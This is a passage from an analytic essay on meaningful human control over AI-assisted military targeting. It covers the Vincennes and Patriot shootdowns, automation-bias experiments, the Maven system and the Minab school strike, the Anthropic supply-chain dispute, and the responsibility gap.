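The last pressure comes from what the organisation counts as good work. The American programmes that Schwarz discusses aim for greater lethality and less time between detecting a target and firing at it, both of which are fairly easy to measure. Mistaken strikes prevented by careful review are much harder to count, because nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise. If the lawyer in the invented strike insisted on half an hour for every file, they would finish only 16 of the 80 nominations in eight hours, and most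 performance charts would make them appear to be the cause of the delay. Bode adds that, unless a higher rule overrides it, what staff routinely do with the software comes to seem normal and appropriate. New reviewers would then learn to treat six minutes as the normal time for a review.

In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) explains why the usual promise to keep "a human in the loop" offers little protection against any of this. He says the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement and draws attention away from earlier stages. Like Roorda, he finds that whether someone is in the loop depends on how widely one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, for example, is in the loop for driving the car but only supervises the loop that keeps its distance from the car in front.

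DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to replace the idea of a human in the loop with meaningful human control as its standard for targeting, with checks at several stages. He doesn't conclude that control is impossible, and his response seems the better one, since people create each of the pressures and could relieve them. For example, a commander could cap the number of target nominations or judge reviewers by the errors they find.

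### Soldiers are part of the system too

A defender of military AI can use the first claim to rebut the second. Soldiers have always worked from other people's files, under other people's rules and deadlines. Armies sorted strangers into suspects and civilians on weak evidence long before they had software to do it. If being part of such an institution is enough to defeat human control, it does so in an army without computers too, and the objection isn't specific to AI. Anyone who raises it has to either condemn modern armed forces in general or accept AI on the same terms as everything else.

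This parity argument works against anyone whose only complaint is that the operator is a small part of a large system, since the F-16 pilot was too. But it doesn't show that AI leaves control as it was, because two arrangements can both fall short of a standard, one much further than the other. Parity could also be a reason to improve how armies treat their human reviewers rather than a defence of the software.

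The usual reply is that people can do things that other parts of the system can't, such as refuse an order. Many armed forces require soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders. Engineers can build limits into a munition, but it can't refuse in the same sense. Refusal is a good safeguard against an order to shoot prisoners, which anyone can see is wrong, but it does little when a well-presented target file lists the wrong building.

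People at every step of the chain can also notice things that nobody asked them to look for, and this may be where software makes the most difference. If five people handle a file in turn, any of them might recognise the address as a school. If software compiles the file and only the lawyer and the commander read it, just two people might notice, and both are in a hurry. An army that keeps its commander "in the loop" but replaces its analysts may therefore lose some control that the parity argument leaves out.

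Soldiers can also be punished, which gives them a reason to take care. Software has no such reason, though the people who build and use it do.

Schwarz also replies that an operator who gets a questionable order from a commander probably knows something about that commander's training, preferences and biases, and can judge whether to object. The operator knows nothing comparable about an opaque program. This is true of people who work closely together, but less so when a target comes from a different command, as it can in NATO. Even then, an officer with doubts can telephone the analyst, ask where the information came from, and ask follow-up questions, though the answers may be wrong.

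All these replies depend on conditions that the institution controls. People need information to refuse, time to notice problems, and colleagues who can answer their questions. Armies often failed to provide these things before AI, as the parity argument holds, but if software makes them scarcer, that is still a specific reason to object.

The first claim also goes too far in treating the institution only as an obstacle to control. A lone soldier with a rifle is not a cog in an organisation, but can know very little about a compound 50 kilometres away. The F-16 pilot could bomb such a compound with any confidence only because the organisation had done the work beforehand. Organisations also keep records, which let someone find out later what went wrong. Software could similarly log what each reviewer saw, how long they looked and what they changed, which would make some failures easier to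 find than if they had happened in a commander's head. This counts in favour of distributed control, provided somebody reads the logs and can act on them.

### Elected leaders and software suppliers

If the pressures inside a military wear down people's judgement, one remedy is for outsiders, most obviously elected leaders, to set limits that the military can't relax by itself. NATO's governments approve the rules of engagement, and legislatures decide what armed forces may buy.

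DiNapoli cites a 2024 White House framework that prohibited federal agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because the president heads the American chain of command, this limit came from the top of the chain, whereas one from Congress would come from outside it. The limit also had the weakness that DiNapoli finds in all talk of loops, since an official who forwarded a machine's summary to the president without checking it might well count as a human in the loop.

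The Pentagon has promised less elsewhere. In 2024, Craig Martell, then its chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

Private companies can set limits as well, through their contracts and through the way they train their models. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, regard this as a threat. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over six parts of a decision that AI supports:

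- which outputs may inform which actions
- which models handle a task
- when a model changes
- what it will refuse to do
- what records exist
- who gives final approval

A supplier can weaken this authority by building restrictions into a model, updating it, threatening to withdraw it or keeping its workings secret. Staff may also slowly adapt to what a convenient product allows. Wei and Shu point out that none of this requires bad intentions, and that a military can keep a person in the loop while a company determines which options that person gets. This extends the sceptics' mechanism beyond the military, since a supplier's policy department may make some of the choices that determine what an officer sees on screen.

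Their main example is the dispute between the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes a court order saying that the department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition in which Anthropic says the department insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

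The two sides never agreed on those terms. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and on 3 March Hegseth formally found that it posed a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in work for the department.

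The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one of the designations on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim". Lin held that the statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, didn't cover a company's good-faith enforcement of contractual limits.

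The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority judges decided that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation. They had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well, but said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

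Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not yet decided, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. In the meantime, the September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own work but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

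Both sides could say they were defending control. The department wanted authority over every lawful use of a system it relied on, while Anthropic wanted to keep its model out of weapons that kill without a person's decision. A state can have complete authority over a weapon that no person supervises, so the department could have got everything it asked for without any officer gaining more say over an attack.

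Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the military should make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports his view that the company's two exceptions covered broad areas of use and did not interfere with those decisions. His view is plausible for a contract clause, which works rather like a rule of engagement because everyone knows it in advance. It is less convincing for restrictions trained into a model, which take effect during an operation, perhaps in a situation neither side foresaw. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a policy institute that supports the department, likewise stresses the uncertainty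 a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

Both sides also appealed to the model's unpredictability. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and a colleague suggested that this helped to justify the department's distrust. Amodei argues that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. If a model is so unpredictable that a military should worry about its supplier, the military should presumably also worry about letting the model choose targets.

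A supplier's limits are a fragile way to protect human judgement. They can hold when commanders and politicians want fewer restrictions, but a military can look for another supplier. A company's executives don't answer for the conduct of a war, and voters can't remove them. A law that applied to every supplier would avoid these problems, if a legislature were willing to pass one. Neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs.

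Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software that sits between commercial models and military decisions. The software would choose among interchangeable models, apply the state's rules, keep records and require human approval before any action with serious consequences. They want officers to be able to reject an output and see where it came from. The proposal is untested, and Wei and Shu keep secret the inner workings of the architecture they promote. It would make a military less dependent on any one company, but it would also let that military decide what its software will not do and how much time a reviewer has for each file.

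## What people in the chain actually change

Supporters of distributed control expect people along the chain to catch one another's mistakes, but sceptics doubt that they do. The disagreement is partly factual, and some arithmetic helps show which facts matter.

Suppose 10 percent of the targets a military nominates are wrong, and three people review every nomination in turn. Each reviewer catches half of the errors they see, and one reviewer's misses are unrelated to another's. The share of nominations that are wrong falls to 5 percent after the first review, 2.5 percent after the second, and 1.25 percent after the third.

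If all three instead rely on the same machine-written summary, they may all miss the same errors. In that case the first reviewer still catches half, but the other two catch nothing more, so 5 percent remain wrong. Both arrangements produce three signatures per target, so they look equally safe to anyone who only counts signatures, but the second lets through four times as many errors.

A fourth reviewer would halve the remaining errors in the first arrangement and make no difference in the second. An extra approval is useful to the extent that the reviewer can find out something the others couldn't, for example from a recent photograph. Giving the second reviewer a different source may therefore help more than adding a third.

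Real cases will usually fall between the two. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and 40 of those errors can't be detected from the summary, careful reviewers could eventually remove the other 60, but the 40 would remain however many people read the summary.

Adding people can also make each of them less careful. If three reviewers each catch only a fifth of the errors because they count on the others, about 5.1 percent of the nominations stay wrong. A single reviewer who caught half the errors would do slightly better.

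The calculation also assumes that reviewers only remove errors. In practice they can reject good nominations and turn correct information into a false report.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting small Iranian boats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the Iranian military. The Airbus was on its regular route to Dubai with some 290 people on board. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles.

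The crew thought they were firing at an F-14 fighter that was descending towards them. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar with control of the weapons, had recorded something quite different. The aircraft was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending the code that the control tower had assigned to it. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces what people at each level made of this information:

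- **The identification supervisor** picked up a brief signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the supervisor had left the equipment set to the area around the airport after the Airbus moved on. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the F-14 report.
- **The tactical information coordinator** kept reporting that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Three others supported him, perhaps without checking for themselves.
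- **The captain's adviser on air warfare** passed these reports on as fact. A glance at the console in front of him would have shown that they were wrong. He later explained that he "had no reason to doubt them".
- **The captain**, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the boats and relied on his adviser. The large screens he was watching couldn't display altitude.
- **The regional commander**, an admiral on another ship, heard from the Vincennes that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that Rogers intended to attack it. He agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

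The admiral's approval added hardly any information, because he based it on what the Vincennes had told him. But his headquarters had a separate source, a timetable it had sent its ships five days earlier. It showed that Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas on Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. His staff kept the airline schedules in the operations office but hadn't marked them on the display they used to follow the fighting. The flight also left 27 minutes late. Anyone who connected the aircraft with the timetable would have had about three minutes to raise the alarm.

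Rogers had also moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, leaving that officer's usual post to someone less experienced. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, which covered the Middle East, concluded that this had removed a double check on the reports. He thought Rogers couldn't have foreseen the problem because the arrangement had worked so well in training.

People in the chain made some difference. The adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected none of the radar signals he would expect from a fighter. The crew also broadcast repeated warnings, which went unanswered. But waiting helps only if someone uses the time to identify the aircraft. USS Sides, another American ship nearby, was also tracking it. Its crew judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired, according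 to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and wanted to censure the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report determined Rogers's decision, since Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had left a partly military airfield, ignored his warnings and was flying straight at him. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report might not have saved anyone. The investigators could establish from the recordings what the crew got wrong, but not what Rogers would have done with better information.

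It is also unclear why the coordinator misread the altitude. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes a similar passage on stress and "unconscious distortion of data". *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, considers whether the computer's track numbers for Flight 655 and a second aircraft were swapped. If so, the crew may have been reading the wrong plane's altitude, and a calmer operator might have made the same mistake.

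Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the incident as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it. Crowe, by contrast, says Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and that this was a matter for human judgement. But the spoken reports gave the wrong altitude while the screens showed the right one, so in this case the people made the information worse.

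### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, by contrast, American Patriot air defense missile batteries classified friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, and nobody corrected the error in time. The batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April (FlightGlobal, 2004), killing three airmen.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot batteries operated largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. This would have made sense under heavy missile attack, but over 30 days the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

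When real targets are so rare, even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms and nine genuine ones, so a crew that believed every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five. The true error rate must have been far lower than in this example. But the Board estimated that some 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure had many chances to occur.

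The crews could in principle have held their fire, but they had little to base that decision on. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak. Aegis ships and radar aircraft were monitoring the same sky, but the military had no dependable way to combine their data.

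The people with the most time to prevent the shootdowns were those who could have fixed Mode IV in the years before the war. Friendly aircraft were supposed to identify themselves with this coded signal, but it had performed badly in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that this had never led to a proper repair, which could have protected friendly aircraft without relying on anyone's judgement in the last few seconds.

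This fits the claim that much of the control over an attack comes long before it. It also gives sceptics a good example, because parts of the institution knew about the fault and did not fix it. The Board recommended giving operators more control, along with changes to the software, the displays and operator training. Without those changes, a crew with more authority would still have seen the same wrong label.

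### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure how often people accept bad advice, which accident inquiries can't. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

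After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds per round to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it. Horowitz and Kahn varied all this at random, along with whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants got no advice and had to keep their first answer.

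Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those who knew most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course might make them rely on the software more. People with more confidence in their own ability also changed their answers less often. Those who had got every practice round right did so after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got none right.

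Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. These figures show who is easily influenced, but not how often the influence did harm.

To measure the harm directly, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. They concentrated on the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the public in 9 percent.

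Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. In a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates of following it are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. These estimates are probably more useful, and the cadets still do much better.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, the cadets in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. They take this as evidence of algorithm aversion, though they acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. A larger problem is that the analysis appears to include cadets who were right from the start, got the same answer from the AI and had no reason to change theirs. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with a four in nine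 chance of AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included advice, and the analysis covers 516. If those cadets were included, the 44.4 percent figure is weak evidence of distrust of machines.

The comparison with the public also has weaknesses. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the result, but they don't claim to have proved it. In their model, knowing more about AI made no significant difference by itself.

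Still, if a cadet follows only about one in twelve pieces of bad advice, the earlier assumption that a reviewer catches half the errors may look too pessimistic. But participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they got the AI's advice, whereas the lawyer in the invented strike starts with the software's nomination and looks for reasons to reject it. An army could copy the safer order by having reviewers write down what they think a building is before they see the software's label.

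The cadets also had evidence that could settle the question, while a reviewer who reads "military compound" in a file may have nothing comparable. The "AI" in both studies was only a description attached to advice, so neither study tested how people respond to a current model that can explain itself fluently and be wrong.

Improving the software may also make its users worse at finding the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose better software reduces wrong nominations from 10 to 4 percent, but its reviewer becomes more trusting and catches a tenth of them instead of half. The errors that get through still fall, from 5 to 3.6 per 100 nominations, but the reviewer now removes only 0.4 per 100 instead of 5.

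### Gaza and the Maven system

Kahn and colleagues think early press reports were probably wrong to suggest that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds to decide on a strike. They say, based on later Washington Post reporting, that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement.

If so, people did make an important decision, but it covered a whole category of targets. Suppose a commander accepts anyone whom the software rates as at least 90 percent likely to be a fighter. Even if the ratings are accurate, one in ten of the people rated at exactly 90 percent is not a fighter. Whether a later reviewer notices these errors depends on how long the review takes and what else the reviewer can see, and both are disputed.

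There are more figures, mostly about speed, for the Maven Smart System, an American platform that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which units such as the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut targeting time by a factor of 100, and 20 people could perform about as well as a 2003 targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff.

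The sceptics worry about losing people who might notice something odd, and here that loss could be large. Many of the 2,000 presumably did routine work that software does better. It isn't clear how often they also caught errors, or whether the remaining twenty have time to catch them.

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that, according to the Defense Department, Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy. This suggests that people still have a good deal to check, though it does not mean that 40 percent of Maven's targets are mistaken. The system may fail to recognise a camouflaged lorry without anyone attacking anything, and staff may have other evidence about the objects it does label.

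### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped staff process information quickly but that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

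A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Staff had presumably prepared many of the targets earlier, and different people could have reviewed them in parallel, so 86 seconds isn't the time anyone spent on a decision. Spending half an hour on each target would take 500 hours of lawyers' time, or about 21 lawyers working around the clock. A military that wants to attack this fast can either employ enough reviewers or give each target less attention.

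On the first day, a missile strike destroyed part of a busy elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN-backed mission counted 157 deaths; UN and Iranian officials had earlier put the toll at 168 or more, including more than 100 children under 12. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon opened an investigation but had not published the results by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what is known about how the targeting failed therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, especially Bloomberg's.

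By these accounts, the school had once been inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but was later walled off from it. The school had its own entrance and website, and satellite pictures showed a playground. But the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst had noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

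An analyst in the chain caught at least part of the error about seven years before the strike, but the work made no difference because it never reached the people choosing targets. If the later reviewers all relied on the main database, their approvals weren't independent checks on what the building was. The useful independent sources were the 2019 note, a recent picture and the school's website.

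Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which also draws on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the failure. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets.

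Legal review may not have been fully independent either. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer can reject such a draft, but a draft based on the same database entry as the target would repeat the claim that the site was military. To test that claim, a lawyer would need another source. The published accounts don't say whether anyone consulted one for the school.

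Several former officials have said the fault lay with people who failed to update the data, not with AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human made the final decision. EconoTimes also relays Bloomberg's claim that Maven recommended the school as a target. These statements are compatible, because software can recommend a target from an old record and a person can approve it without learning that the record is old. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the better question of whether a human had verified that the target was accurate.

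Palantir has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and find inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Such a tool might have prevented this strike if it compared the database with new pictures and the analyst's note, but probably not if it only searched the database for contradictions.

### Errors that people stopped

Human reviewers look less useful than they are because their successes leave little evidence. Inquiries usually follow a disaster, so they cover failed checks in far more detail than successful ones. If a Patriot crew recognised a friendly aircraft and held its fire, there was no wreckage to investigate, and the Defense Science Board's public summary gives no count of such cases. An approved strike leaves a damaged building and a record of who authorised it, but a rejected target nomination may leave only a deleted entry.

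Counting rejections would help, but the number can be hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers reject five nominations out of 100. They may have caught all five errors in the batch, or only five of twenty errors. They may have rejected five valid targets and missed every error. To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out afterwards what the targets really were, including the ones that nobody attacked.

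Comparisons with the same work done without AI are also rare. The false entry for the Minab site was older than the war, so planners without Maven might have used it too. But they might also have chosen fewer targets, and one of them might have had time to check a recent image. The published reports don't show which would have happened. Nor does Maven's hundredfold gain in speed show whether the proportion of wrong targets rose or fell.

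Exercises could answer some of these questions. Staff could plant false nominations among real ones, as researchers did with bad advice in the experiments, and compare teams that use the software with teams that don't. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams to see what happens when people have official instructions to trust an algorithm more than they should.

In a rehearsal of the invented strike, the organisers could plant eight false files among the 80 nominations and have the lawyer and the commander review them separately. If each misses four, their individual scores don't show whether they missed the same four. If their misses are unrelated, about two false files should get past both reviewers. If the same four get past both, the second review caught nothing the first had missed, and the organisers should look for what misled both reviewers.

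## Who is responsible when control is shared

Files planted in an exercise can show which reviewer missed an error. After a real strike kills the wrong people, their relatives and the courts also want to know who should answer for it. There may be no clear answer because many people each contributed a little, because a machine made a choice that no person made, or both.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

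Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave the problem of many hands its name. He was writing about governments, but a targeting staff fits the description well. Combined with the criteria for responsibility in his later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014), the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many officials contribute in many ways to what an organisation does.
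2. People are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions caused it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.
3. In a large organisation, each person usually causes only part of the outcome, knows only part of what is going on, and follows instructions.
4. It is therefore difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the outcome.

Thompson would assign responsibility by examining what each person did and whether their excuse is any good. He thinks the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, distort the idea of responsibility.

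The responsibility gap is a problem about machines. Robert Sparrow (2007) presents it in an article that happens to share the title *Killer Robots* with Article 36's paper:

1. People can fight a war justly only if someone is justly answerable for the deaths in it.
2. Programmers aren't answerable for choices they could neither predict nor control, and a sufficiently autonomous weapon makes such choices.
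3. The officer who sends the weapon isn't answerable either, if the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The weapon isn't answerable, because nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer.
5. Nobody is therefore answerable for the deaths that such a weapon causes, and using it in war is unethical.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a minimal form of respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He allows for accidents, so a weapon breaks the rule only if it is typically impossible to find someone responsible for the deaths it causes.

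Thompson's problem can arise without a machine, since a ministry that works entirely on paper has it too. Sparrow's problem would remain even if no organisation were involved. If an inventor builds a learning weapon alone and sends it to the front, the inventor is the only person to blame, but Sparrow would still doubt that it's fair to blame them for a target the weapon chose.

The remedies differ as well. Clear duties and good records help investigators work out who did what, but they don't help if no person made the choice. Replacing a learning weapon with a predictable one may close that gap, though investigators may still have to work out what part each of 40 people played in the attack.

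Decision support can combine the two problems. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar data and marks each aircraft as friendly or hostile. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the computer's judgement. If the marking is wrong, it is unclear how far to blame the pilot, and many people helped make the computer.

### How wide the gap is

Sparrow's argument concerns weapons with a high degree of autonomy. In his main example, an aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. He compares such machines with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to bear the blame. He thinks a weapon that is merely unpredictable may be enough like long-range artillery for the officer who uses it to accept the risk and the responsibility.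 On his own terms, the argument doesn't apply to a munition that follows fixed settings.

Several critics reject the third premise even for more advanced weapons. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, says that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy. Seumas Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the harm if they used a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. He argues that designers and manufacturers who had the same information share that responsibility.

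Sparrow would answer that an officer who takes a risk doesn't control how it turns out. But this leaves a smaller gap in responsibility than it seems to. If a weapon often chooses the wrong target, its users know or should know this, and releasing it near civilians is reckless. If it very rarely does so, a mistake looks like the kind of accident that Sparrow already allows for.

Responsibility is difficult to assign when a weapon is used constantly and each use carries only a small risk. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 uses, and an army uses it 10,000 times in a war. Each commander may be taking a reasonable risk, but whoever decides to equip the whole army with the weapon should expect about ten mistaken attacks. Responsibility for those attacks lies mainly with those who made that decision, though each attack will look like an isolated accident to investigators.

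The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt discusses in a chapter on civilian harm, calls deaths of this sort "systemic collateral damage", meaning that they result from an institution's rules, procedures and training. She thinks militaries wrongly classify them as accidental. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and argues that any accountability gap in military AI results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. This is probably true of most gaps, but a gap can also arise when careful tests miss a fault that nobody had reason to expect.

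### A subordinate that can't commit a crime

Moral responsibility doesn't guarantee that a court can convict anyone. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) explains that accidents with military AI fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the people involved had no intent or knowledge. The paper replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who compares these accidents with mistakes people make in targeting. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter may indeed also escape conviction.

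One proposed solution comes up often, according to *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*. Command responsibility allows courts to convict superiors over crimes by their subordinates, and it covers superiors who should have known about the crimes, which would be useful against careless users of AI. For military commanders, the statute of the International Criminal Court requires roughly five things:

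- **A crime.** Forces under the commander committed a crime that the court can try.
- **Control.** The commander had effective command, or effective authority, over those forces.
- **Knowledge.** The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
- **Failure to act.** The commander didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for investigation.
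- **Causation.** The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the subordinate is a machine, that requirement is not met, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind and, Seumas Miller argues, machines have no intentions, only functional states that respond to inputs. The operator who released the weapon may not have committed a crime either. In that case, a court that applied the doctrine strictly would have no crime to hold the commander responsible for.

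The remaining elements adapt better to machines. A commander has more control over a machine than over soldiers because it can't decide to disobey, but less if nobody can recall it. The evidence that should have alerted the commander would be test results and earlier malfunctions rather than reports of abuse. A commander can't punish a munition, but can restrict it, withdraw it or report the failure. A court could also ask whether a smaller search area would have prevented the deaths.

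Prosecutors could instead charge commanders with crimes of their own. An officer who sends a weapon into a market knowing that it will attack civilians can be guilty even though the weapon can't be. But that charge is hard to bring against an officer who was only careless. Legislatures could create an offence for careless use of such weapons, and military law may already allow punishment for neglect of duty. Neither approach would make the machine a subordinate in the sense that command responsibility requires.

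### Control as what a commander needs

Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), uses the doctrine to define meaningful human control. A US Army lawyer, he points out that commanders are responsible for an operation without controlling every pull of a trigger. Meaningful human control is whatever control they need to meet that responsibility. Designers of an autonomous weapon would have to ensure that commanders can:

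- understand what the weapon can and can't do, and explain this to their forces
- limit at least when and where it operates
- investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

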